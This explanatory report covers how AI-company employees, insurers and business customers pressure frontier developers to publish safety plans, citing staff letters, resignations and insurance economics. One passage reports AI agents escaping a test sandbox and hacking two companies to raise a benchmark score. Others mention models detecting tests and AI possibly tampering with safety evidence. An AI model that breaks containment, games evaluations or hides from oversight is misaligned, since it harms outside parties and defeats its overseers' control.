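# How employees, insurers and enterprise customers press AI developers to publish safety plans

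## What a published safety plan is and who outside government can demand one

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. All three publish documents about safety, but none has produced the end-to-end safety plan that its critics want. Such a plan would explain how the company means to keep AI safe, from today's models through to systems far more capable than people.

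In December 2025, *AI 'less regulated than sandwiches'* (Davies, 2025) reported on a study by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, which concluded that eight leading companies had no credible plan for preventing catastrophe. The study's evidence sheet, *Existential Safety Strategy* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), records no public quantitative safety plan at Google DeepMind and no strategy of any kind at Meta. Little had changed by the following summer, when seven outside experts graded nine companies for the institute's *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2026). On preparation for AI that might threaten human survival, Anthropic and OpenAI shared the highest grade, a D+, and six companies failed. Because the institute is a campaigner, the grades deserve some caution, but it is easier to check whether a company has published a plan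 than whether its grade is fair.

Governments can order AI developers to publish safety plans, and a few have begun to. Three groups outside government also have some leverage over developers: their employees, the insurers who cover their losses and the businesses that buy from them.

### Four kinds of safety document

People use "safety plan" loosely. For example, the guide *All the labs AI safety plans* (2025) is about safety frameworks, which are narrower. Anthropic publishes several kinds of document, so its papers are convenient for comparing them.

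A system card is a report on one model that the developer releases with it. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier models, contributed an evaluation to the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September. Its staff had access for ten business days and gave the model five tasks. They wanted to know whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was building the model. They did not assess whether Anthropic was keeping to the thresholds in its own policies. Readers can learn a good deal about Opus 5.5 from this sort of document, but not much about what Anthropic will do with a later, stronger model.

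A safety framework is a company policy in which an AI developer lists the dangerous abilities it will test for and says what it will do when a model shows one. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted something similar. The main part of the July 2026 version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is a table of abilities, such as giving significant help to someone with an undergraduate science degree who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon. For each ability, Anthropic sets out the precautions it plans to take itself and those it thinks the whole industry should take, though it does not promise to meet the industry standard alone.

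Unlike a framework, which sets out what a company will do if certain conditions arise, a risk report assesses how dangerous the company's models are now, with safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify carrying on. Anthropic has promised such a report every three to six months, covering every model it has released and certain models that it uses only internally. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, presents much of its argument as numbered claims that readers can challenge one at a time. One is that the company is very unlikely to have overlooked a severe misalignment running through all of a model's behavior. (A misaligned model pursues aims its makers did not intend.) Outsiders can write risk reports too. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risks from AI agents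 working inside those companies.

A published safety argument may not persuade outside reviewers. Anthropic concluded in its February 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from AI automating research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

An end-to-end safety plan would start with the models in a risk report and cover each later stage of capability the company expects to reach. For each stage, it would set out what the company will rely on to keep control, how people will know if that has failed, and what they will do next. The nearest published example is probably Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals with target dates. One goal was to build an in-house method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters that was at least as good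 as the combined efforts of the hundreds of outsiders it pays for such discoveries. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives the target date as January 1, 2027, and reports that the company met the goal on October 6, 2026. That is a checkable goal and a real result, but Anthropic describes the roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", and a list of projects with dates does not show how the company will get from here to systems beyond human ability.

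### An example: when AI does the safety research

What would a company do if its own AI were doing most of its safety research and nobody could reliably check the work?

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026. In its prospectus, which Nolan (2026) quotes at length in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, the company told investors that its models "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research" and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are may decline. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR's staff agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but had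 no part in its investigation, judged from the published evidence that Anthropic had also passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its framework.

Anthropic's framework sets a threshold at the point when models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI is plausibly the reason that progress has doubled in pace. At that stage, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search them for problems, including any that AI systems cause. It will also test its own auditing methods and publish its findings in a risk report that at least one outside party reviews. It recommends that any developer at this stage make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that the argument carefully account for the chance that AI has tampered with the evidence.

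That is respectable for a framework, because it has a trigger, a set of measures and a standard of proof. A plan would have to explain how anyone could meet the standard, which is the hard part because some of the proposed checks are themselves AI. The August risk report even includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the risk assessment. Asking Claude for comments does no harm, but it would be a problem if the company relied mainly on Claude's opinion.

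A plan would also have to cover what happens if the argument fails. In an appendix to the framework, Anthropic commits to delaying development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. For situations outside the appendix, it says only that it "would strongly consider pausing". A plan would set out when the company would pause, including what evidence would start a pause, what evidence would end it, and which parts of the research people would take back from AI systems in the meantime.

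Anthropic argues in its defense that nobody can yet specify which tests will settle these questions. That seems a fair reason to leave out the tests, but it is a weaker one for leaving out the decision, since a company can say today what it will do if the tests never become good enough.

### Why a developer may prefer not to publish

Ignorance, then, is one reason for the gap. Other reasons have to do with who will read the document.

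Plaintiffs' lawyers can use a published safety plan against the developer. A developer that names a danger and a safeguard has acknowledged in writing that it foresaw the harm, and if it later skips the safeguard, a court can judge it against its own plan. In November 2026, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported new lawsuits against AI companies over loss of control. Anthropic has described dangers at length despite this legal risk. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in the company's 335-page prospectus. But companies that sell shares have to disclose risks, and a warning tends to protect the company that gives it, while a promise tends to expose it to liability. So legal exposure probably does most to discourage the part of a plan that critics most want, which is what the company will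 do.

Rivals also read these documents. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research, then redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible for such measurements, but it justifies withholding less of a safety plan, because a competitor learns little about training models from a rule about when to stop training them. Some critics would allow almost no exception for rivals. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for companies to be transparent about "everything but the model weights", the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so that outside groups can check their work.

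Under earlier versions of its framework, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this "broke promises that many people relied upon" for important decisions. Analysts at GovAI thought it better, on balance, to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that the company would not follow in practice. An executive at another developer could conclude from either view that a specific promise is harder to take back than a vague one.

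### What employees, insurers and customers can withhold

Employees can withhold their labor, and frontier research depends on people who are hard to replace, at least for now. Ortutay notes that Anthropic's prospectus lists failure to retain key staff among the risks to its business. Employees also have knowledge that no outsider has. Anthropic commits to showing its unredacted risk reports to at least 200 of them, and notes that they will be able to raise concerns if the public version omits too much. How freely employees can speak depends partly on their contracts. *OpenAI #8*, by thezvi, recounts a 2024 dispute over OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements, which forbid current or former staff to criticize the company, and an open letter from the same period demanding that AI staff have a "right to warn" boards, regulators and the public about risks without retaliation.

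An insurer can charge a developer more, or it can refuse cover or exclude AI losses from the policy, which leaves the developer to pay for those losses itself. But Anthropic told its investors, in a passage that Nolan quotes, that no single insurer, and potentially not the whole industry, may have the capacity to pay for a catastrophic AI incident. Insurers cannot threaten to withdraw cover they could never offer, so any leverage they have probably comes from smaller losses.

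Business customers can withhold revenue by declining to sign or renew a contract, or by holding out for better terms. In the prospectus, Anthropic also warned that its dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to ask for extra protection in their contracts. That dispute is political, but a missing safety plan could cost a developer sales in the same way.

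A demand from a customer or an insurer doesn't necessarily lead an AI developer to publish anything. A bank, for example, can get what it needs from a confidential briefing. Employees, by contrast, already have much of the information but have difficulty making it public.

### How to tell whether pressure worked

It is easy to credit a campaign with a change that would have come anyway. Four questions help to separate the cases.

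A demand has to be specific for anyone to show that a company refused it. A request to take safety seriously is too vague, but a company can clearly meet or refuse a request to publish, by a given date, what it will do if it cannot check its AI's safety research.

It is often easy to check whether a framework changed afterward, and when. Anthropic, for example, keeps a public page with each version of its policy and the date it took effect.

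Most claims that a demand caused a company to change are probably hard to support, because laws, incidents and competition push companies too. The Future of Life Institute observed that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as compliance deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached. Campaigners in those months could have credited their own pressure for changes the companies made to comply with the law. Better evidence would be a company naming the demand as its reason, a change at the company under pressure but not at its competitors, or a change well before any law required it.

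Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each committed to pause development if their systems approached certain danger thresholds, and that all four had weakened or dropped the commitment by July 2026. A tally of successes from the year they made those pledges would now need correcting.

Groups can also win changes that are not published plans. In March 2026 Anthropic posted an updated policy against retaliation, with more channels for staff who want to report breaches of the framework, which may help employees a good deal. Another such change is better access for third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test a developer's models or review its safety work. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes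 settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had only Anthropic's internal version to work from, and Anthropic could veto publication, though it redacted nothing. For the assessment that METR published 16 days later, Anthropic gave the evaluators extensive non-public data and let them disclose whether it had made redactions. These evaluators saw far more than their colleagues had, but the public could read their main conclusions without seeing most of the evidence that had persuaded them.

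## The case that employees can change what AI companies do

The first reason to think employees could get more out of a developer than outside campaigners can is their access to information. Many of Anthropic's staff routinely work with the evidence that persuaded METR's evaluators. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter of June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote that AI companies know a great deal they don't publish about what their systems can do and how well their safeguards work. The signers said the companies had only weak obligations to share this information with governments and none to share it with the public. Until governments could oversee the companies properly, they argued, staff would be "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public".

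Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". Korbak, for instance, had investigated why the written reasoning of some of OpenAI's newest models had become harder to monitor, which an outsider could hardly have done. But Balesni was working for Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, when he became one of the first people to notice that models could tell when someone was testing them. Spotting risks early probably depends more on access than on employment, though for now employees have much more access.

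Skilled staff are also scarce. OpenAI told a court that its unusual structure made it harder to attract and keep them, because every significant competitor could offer ordinary shares. (*Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the filing.) A company that will restructure partly to suit recruits has some reason to listen to them about safety. Published promises can help with hiring too. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, quotes Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, who accused the company of using its charter "to attract and retain idealistic talent". If a promise helps a company hire, breaking it should lose the company some recruits.

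One resignation rarely hurts a company with thousands of employees. But if most of a research team leaves at once, the work stops, and the company can't hire replacements in time. Still, each person would rather not go first. An open letter helps because everyone can see how many others have signed before anyone has to quit.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

Google's staff had some success with this method in 2018. The company had a contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used machine learning to identify objects in drone footage. About 4,000 of the roughly 85,000 employees at Google's parent company signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and around a dozen resigned. The signers wanted Google to cancel the project, and to draft, publicize and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology.

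Google gave way on much of this within about two months. In June the head of its cloud business told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. A week later Pichai published a set of AI principles and listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms. He added that Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity. The signers therefore got less than the ban they had asked for, and the Pentagon carried on with other contractors. But they did get the published policy they had demanded, which makes this the closest precedent for what critics of AI developers want now.

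In February 2025 Google deleted the list. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, explained that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that, among other things, supports national security. In 2018, employees had asked for a policy that Google would enforce, but Google had kept the power to rewrite it. The list still lasted more than six years, which is fairly long for a corporate promise. But the Maven contract was small for a company of Google's size, so giving it up cost little. Following a safety plan could mean giving up far more, since a developer might have to hold back its best model while a rival released one.

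### The OpenAI staff letter, November 2023

OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Three days later, 747 of the company's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).

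The board had resisted at first. The letter's signers alleged that the directors had said that destroying OpenAI would be consistent with its mission (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023). The research scientist Noam Brown warned that without Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, there would be "no OpenAI left to govern". The company announced a deal on November 21. By the end of the month, Altman was officially back under a new initial board (Fortune, 2023).

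No other group of AI staff has shown as much power as OpenAI's, but they had several advantages that a safety campaign would probably lack. Their statement, quoted in Personnel Today, said Microsoft had assured them of jobs for everyone at OpenAI. The directors could meet the demand quickly, and anyone could see whether they had. Investors also supported the staff. Fortune (2023) pointed out that venture capital firms could have seen their stakes fall to nothing, and its writer understood that one of those firms had helped draft the petition.

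Sam Altman's reinstatement showed that employees can make a frontier developer reverse a major decision within days, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes they will use that power to restrain developers. To restore Altman as chief executive, OpenAI's staff forced out most of a nonprofit board that existed to put the company's mission ahead of its profits. It would be unfair to call this a vote against safety, since the board had publicly criticized Altman's candor and had not given the staff a safety reason for firing him.

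If researchers threatened to leave over a missing safety plan, Anthropic would be the most plausible candidate to promise to hire them all, because people who had quit OpenAI founded it in 2021 and have long presented it as the more careful company. However, it now competes with OpenAI to build more capable AI.

### The Right to Warn letter, June 2024

Only 13 people signed the Right to Warn letter. Eleven were current or former OpenAI staff and two had worked or still worked at Google DeepMind. They called on AI companies to commit to four principles:

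1. A company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism of it over risk, and will not punish critics by interfering with financial benefits that have already vested.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to its board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, as long as they protect trade secrets.
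4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

In the last principle, the signers accepted that staff should try a company's anonymous process before going public if that process was adequate. Where no adequate process existed, they wanted staff to be free to go straight to the public, because ordinary whistleblower protections mainly cover illegal acts and many of the risks that worried the signers involved nothing illegal.

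The signatures support the complaint. All four current OpenAI employees who signed did so anonymously, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of any company to sign by name. Altman had recently had to back down from exit terms that threatened departing employees' stock.

In a statement to Axios for *OpenAI insiders' call*, OpenAI agreed that rigorous debate was crucial and pointed to its anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee led by directors and company safety leaders. Both are reasonable, but the company runs both, and the signers had asked for a route to regulators and an independent body. They could not press the point because there were only 13 of them and they had not threatened to leave. However, anyone can apply their four specific tests to a company's contracts and policies. If a company met all four, its staff could safely tell people if it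 had no plan for very powerful AI, but the company would not have to write one.

### Former staff against OpenAI's restructuring, 2025

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control. It later proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit against shareholders' interests. The new corporation would run the business and the nonprofit would lose control of it.

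Former employees opposed the plan through the courts first. On April 11, 2025, Markov and 11 others asked to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, accusing the company of abandoning the mission that had attracted them. OpenAI replied that its nonprofit would remain and its mission would stay the same. The judge refused to admit the brief, finding that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal issues.

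They had more success with state officials. Ten former employees joined law professors, economists and nonprofit groups in signing Not for Private Gain, a letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It argued that the two officials could legally enforce the nonprofit's duty to the public, and would lose that power if control passed to the new corporation. It asked them to send OpenAI a long list of questions and to stop the restructuring.

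The safeguards the signers wanted to protect include a promise in OpenAI's charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The promise is a rare example of a developer publishing what it will do late in the race to build AGI. The signers pointed out that OpenAI had not said publicly whether the new corporation would honor it.

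On May 5 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. In a letter to employees quoted by Fortune (2025), Altman said the decision followed talks with civic leaders and the offices of the two attorneys general. He didn't mention former staff, though ProMarket (2025) discusses the reversal alongside the open letter. The attorneys general probably deserve most of the credit, because they could block the deal. The former employees seem to have helped by explaining to those officials, as insiders, what the old structure was for.

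They did not get everything. OpenAI still turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and dropped the caps on investors' profits that they had wanted to keep. *Not For Private Gain* (2025), their update from May, said the new proposal "might be a step in the right direction" but that OpenAI needed to provide more detail.

These campaigns often involve the same people. Of the five former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter by name, four also signed the court brief, and two of those four, Jacob Hilton and Daniel Kokotajlo, also signed the letter to the attorneys general. A small group of former staff can keep an issue under discussion for years, but they have already left the company, so they can't stop work by quitting.

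### Pacing the Frontier, July 2026

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score better on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

The statement is a few sentences long. Its signers note that leading AI companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. They see "a real risk" that capabilities will then grow faster than anyone can understand or control, so the world may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has the tools to slow everyone down together. Their one request is therefore that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed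 "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

That reasoning doesn't require anyone to slow down yet. The thezvi blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* calls this a deliberate and good choice. People could sign without believing that the time to act had come or agreeing on how bad things might get. The drafters also avoided the word "pause" and did not mention extinction.

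The request had 1,134 signatures on its first day (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and 1,324 by August 2 (Willison, 2026). In October, Korbak and colleagues put the number from OpenAI at 394. Shortly after publication, Andrew Trask compared the signatures with the number of people who listed each company as their employer on LinkedIn. His figures, quoted by thezvi, show that about 10% of staff at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed. These figures are rough and probably understate support among researchers, since the organizers seem to have concentrated on senior people. Even so, far fewer OpenAI employees signed this request, which carried no threat, than threatened to quit over Altman's firing in 2023, when nearly all of them did.

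The signers included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that AI progress might "at some point in the future" become so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic said its own research pointed to the need for such tools. Neither company promised in its endorsement to do anything by itself.

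It's hard to call this pressure on the companies, because the request went to Washington and the people who would normally receive a staff demand had signed it. An employer can endorse such a letter without changing its policies or publishing anything about its own plans.

Some signers asked for more in their personal comments. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted developers to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted more transparency about how companies train frontier models and use them internally, including the risks and the safeguards. A demand like that with a deadline would be close to a demand for a safety plan, but it would probably have attracted fewer signatures, and perhaps none from the executives.

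Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the statement was "softpedaling". He argued that if experts disagreed this badly about whether a bridge would collapse, the authorities would close it, and its engineers would look foolish for opening their statement with the prospect of better commutes. thezvi agreed with much of this but replied that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures and less corporate support. That may be right, in which case the support of 1,300 people for a mild request is weak evidence that they would back a demanding one.

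Altman said that OpenAI had paused some of its model training, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that he attributed the pause to the Hugging Face breach, the first security incident he had felt "viscerally".

### The Coxon resignation, September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought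 private companies should not be deciding alone whether to build such systems.

His colleagues' replies matter more for the question of published plans. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he credited the company for its efforts but admitted it had no plan yet "to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, said more senior employees tended to be more worried. A third safety researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

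Outside graders had already inferred from the lack of a document that no developer had a credible plan. Hubinger, a serving head of research, then confirmed this about his own company in a social media post under his own name. His post disclosed the point more plainly than years of official documents had, though it is no substitute for a plan. He also said that the risk from current models was low. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) found that most headlines left out this caveat.

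Coxon had less to reveal. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners. The headline called him a whistleblower, though he was giving his view of where the industry was heading.

Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, according to Lichtenberg (2026), *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. Within about 48 hours of Coxon's post, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell". Lichtenberg doubts that Coxon's argument was any better than the earlier ones. He notes that by September most Americans opposed new data centers and the public was ready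 to hear bad news about AI. He also cites work by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein on "availability cascades", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. An employee thinking of resigning in protest can't count on a similar audience.

Neither company commented immediately (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Four days after the resignation, Amodei promised outside evaluators a permanent place inside Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). But *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives faster AI progress and the Hugging Face incident as his reasons. The plan that Hubinger said was missing has not appeared.

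### Shares, exits and cheap endorsements

Many employees own shares in their company, so they lose money if a safety commitment delays a product. One objection is that the 2023 letter shows what staff do when their interests match their investors', and that nobody should expect the same unity when those interests conflict. But some people have acted against their own finances. Markov told Goldman that a large fraction of his life savings was in OpenAI shares and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk's lawsuit succeeded. Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He kept his OpenAI shares, but he attacked OpenAI too, so it's hard to see a financial motive.

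Such cases make the individuals more believable, but they don't show that hundreds of colleagues would do the same, and a company can survive losing a few idealists. Shares can also make people more independent, because someone who has already made a fortune can afford to quit. Axios notes that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had presumably waited until their stock vested.

A second worry is that the people who leave are the ones a safety campaign most needs inside. They lose access to new models and internal arguments, and the staff who remain are on average less concerned. Coxon described colleagues who saw the hazards clearly but carried on because they thought a competitor would move faster if they stopped, which is a reasonable belief from inside one company. The 2025 restructuring shows that former staff can still be effective, but that dispute was about charters and corporate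 control, which people can study from outside. Someone who left OpenAI in 2024 cannot say how a 2026 model behaved in testing, so leaving suits arguments about how a company governs itself better than arguments about whether its latest model is safe.

Defenders of Pacing the Frontier have a fair answer to the objection that companies endorse letters that bind them to nothing. Schulman signed partly because the statement would help establish "common knowledge", meaning that researchers at each company would know that their rivals were worried too, and that their rivals knew the same about them. That could make a later, more demanding agreement easier to reach, but only if somebody proposes one. In these campaigns, no frontier developer's staff threatened to leave unless the company published a plan for AI beyond human ability, so nobody knows how a company would respond to that threat.

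Employees may not have long to test whether they can change what AI companies do. Their threat to leave works because researchers are hard to replace, but Pacing the Frontier says its signers' employers believe they could be close to automating AI research. If the companies are right, employees will have the least power to stop the work around the time a safety plan matters most.

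## The case that insurers can act as private regulators

If companies automate AI research, employees will lose much of their leverage, but insurers won't lose theirs in the same way. An insurer has a reason to interfere in a client's business because it has agreed to pay for the client's accidents. Legal scholars call such interference "regulation by insurance".

Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors, argue in the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* that insurers can more than offset the moral hazard that insurance creates, which is the tendency to take less care once someone else bears the loss. Many economists find this counterintuitive, but once an insurer has sold a policy, it keeps whatever it saves by preventing a loss. It can also attract customers by requiring a cheap precaution and passing on some of the savings. Because it handles claims from many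 clients, it often knows better than they do which precautions are worth paying for.

### How an insurer can change a client's conduct

The simplest tool is the premium, the regular price of a policy. When an insurer charges careful clients less, each client can decide whether a precaution is worth its cost. Auto insurers, for example, often give a 20% discount to drivers who install Lojack, a transmitter that helps recover stolen cars. Ben-Shahar and Logue point out that the device also deters thieves from stealing other people's cars. An insurer with thousands of policies has a reason to pay for that benefit, though a single driver doesn't.

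Most policies also require clients to pay the first part of any loss, called the deductible, which keeps some of their own money at stake.

An insurer can also refuse to cover a company, or cover it only if it adopts a particular practice. In the 2010s insurers were nervous about covering cyberattacks because they couldn't assess the risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, this nervousness helped make multi-factor authentication, a second proof of identity at login, a standard precaution. An article on the OECD's AI site, *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, recommends that insurers set similar conditions for businesses that use AI, such as showing that they test their systems against attack and have a plan for responding to incidents.

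Insurers send inspectors to check that clients do as they promised. Pollution insurers, for example, have engineers examine how a landfill is built and how its operator disposes of waste. An insurer can also refuse to pay a claim if the client lied on its application, so an AI developer that exaggerated its safeguards could lose its coverage after a disaster.

Insurers sometimes pay for safety research. American auto insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars, and they lobbied the government to require airbags. Baker and Swedloff's *Regulation by Liability Insurance* lists seven ways liability insurers act as regulators, including pricing, contract design, research and dealings with public regulators.

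### Trout's framework

These examples show that insurers sometimes reduce harm, but critics list cases where they didn't. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) tries to explain the difference and applies the explanation to frontier AI. Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells AI insurance. Trout discloses this in the paper and says that AIUC did not fund the research. The affiliation still warrants a little caution about the paper's enthusiasm for insurance, though Trout finds little reason to require cover for small and medium-sized product accidents, the kind AIUC and its competitors were selling at the time.

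Trout starts from an ideal case in which a company has no insurance, understands its risks perfectly and must pay for all the harm it does. Such a company will keep spending on safety until another dollar prevents less than a dollar of harm. An insurer can't improve on that, so it can help only where something distorts the company's decisions.

One familiar distortion is that a judgment-proof company, meaning one too poor to pay the damages a court could award, has little reason to worry about harm beyond what it can pay. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, put this first among the reasons for compulsory AI insurance. By December 2025 Trout had changed position, after asking which developers could survive a $20 billion bill for an accident, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could,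 while many startups probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic were hard to call, because they might be able to raise more money if the accident didn't scare off investors.

Trout now thinks other distortions matter more:

- **Competition.** A developer that stops its chatbot from inventing facts will win customers, so it has a commercial reason to try. Preventing a disaster that may never happen wins few customers, and a startup that falls behind while working on it may not survive.
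- **Shared research.** Basic safety research is expensive, and rivals can use the results without paying for them.
- **Shared reputation.** One company's disaster could bring a public backlash against all of them, but the careless company would bear only part of that cost.
- **Overconfidence.** Founders tend to be optimists, and the company that moves fastest may be the one that most underestimates the danger.
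- **Bailouts.** A company that expects the government to rescue it, or to pay for the clean-up, has less to fear from an accident.

These distortions leave room for improvement, but moral hazard works against it, because clients may take less care when they are insured. A higher policy limit (the most the insurer will pay) can increase moral hazard. Insurance reduces harm overall only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this carelessness. Trout argues that whether they do depends on the risk, the client, the insurer and the insurance market.

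Insurers look most promising as regulators of rare disasters that hurt outsiders. Customers already discipline the seller of a bad product by leaving, but bystanders can't. In the pollution studies that Trout reviews, insurance against frequent small spills sometimes increased harm, whereas insurance against disasters such as oil spills seems to have reduced it. Insurers do badly with harms that take decades to appear, such as asbestos disease, because the careless client may no longer exist by then.

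Insurers can inspect a few large clients more easily than thousands of small ones. Insurance insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of attention.

Specialist insurers are best suited to act as private regulators, especially mutuals, which belong to the companies they insure. A mutual's owners benefit directly when it prevents accidents, and they can put pressure on each other.

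Competition can discourage insurers from paying to make a client safer, because a rival can then offer the safer client a lower price and take the business. An insurer with no rivals keeps the benefit of its spending.

Trout doesn't measure any of these effects, so the framework can show where insurance might reduce harm, but not that the gain would exceed the moral hazard. In AI, there is not yet much evidence on either.

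Whether insurers can act as private regulators also depends on the courts. In March 2025, California's AI policy advisers suggested in a draft report that insurance alone would make companies bear the costs of the harm they do. Comments published by the Institute for Law & AI under the title *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) replied that insurance probably won't work without liability. If a developer doesn't have to pay its victims, it has no liability to insure, and an insurer has no reason to care how safe the developer is.

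### An example with numbers

Suppose a developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a $10 billion loss. The expected loss is $50 million a year. A safeguard that cuts the chance to 0.3% would lower this to $30 million, saving $20 million a year. If it costs $5 million a year, it is worth having.

An insurer cares only about the part of the loss that it would have to pay:

| Most the insurer will pay | Its expected payout per year | Its expected saving from the safeguard |
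|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $1.5 million | $0.6 million |
| $2 billion | $10 million | $4 million |
| $10 billion | $50 million | $20 million |

If cover stops at $300 million, a $5 million safeguard saves the insurer only $0.6 million a year, so the insurer has little reason to demand it. It can't afford a discount large enough to pay for the safeguard, and if it insists anyway, the developer can look for a less demanding insurer. The limit would have to reach $2.5 billion before the insurer's saving covered the cost.

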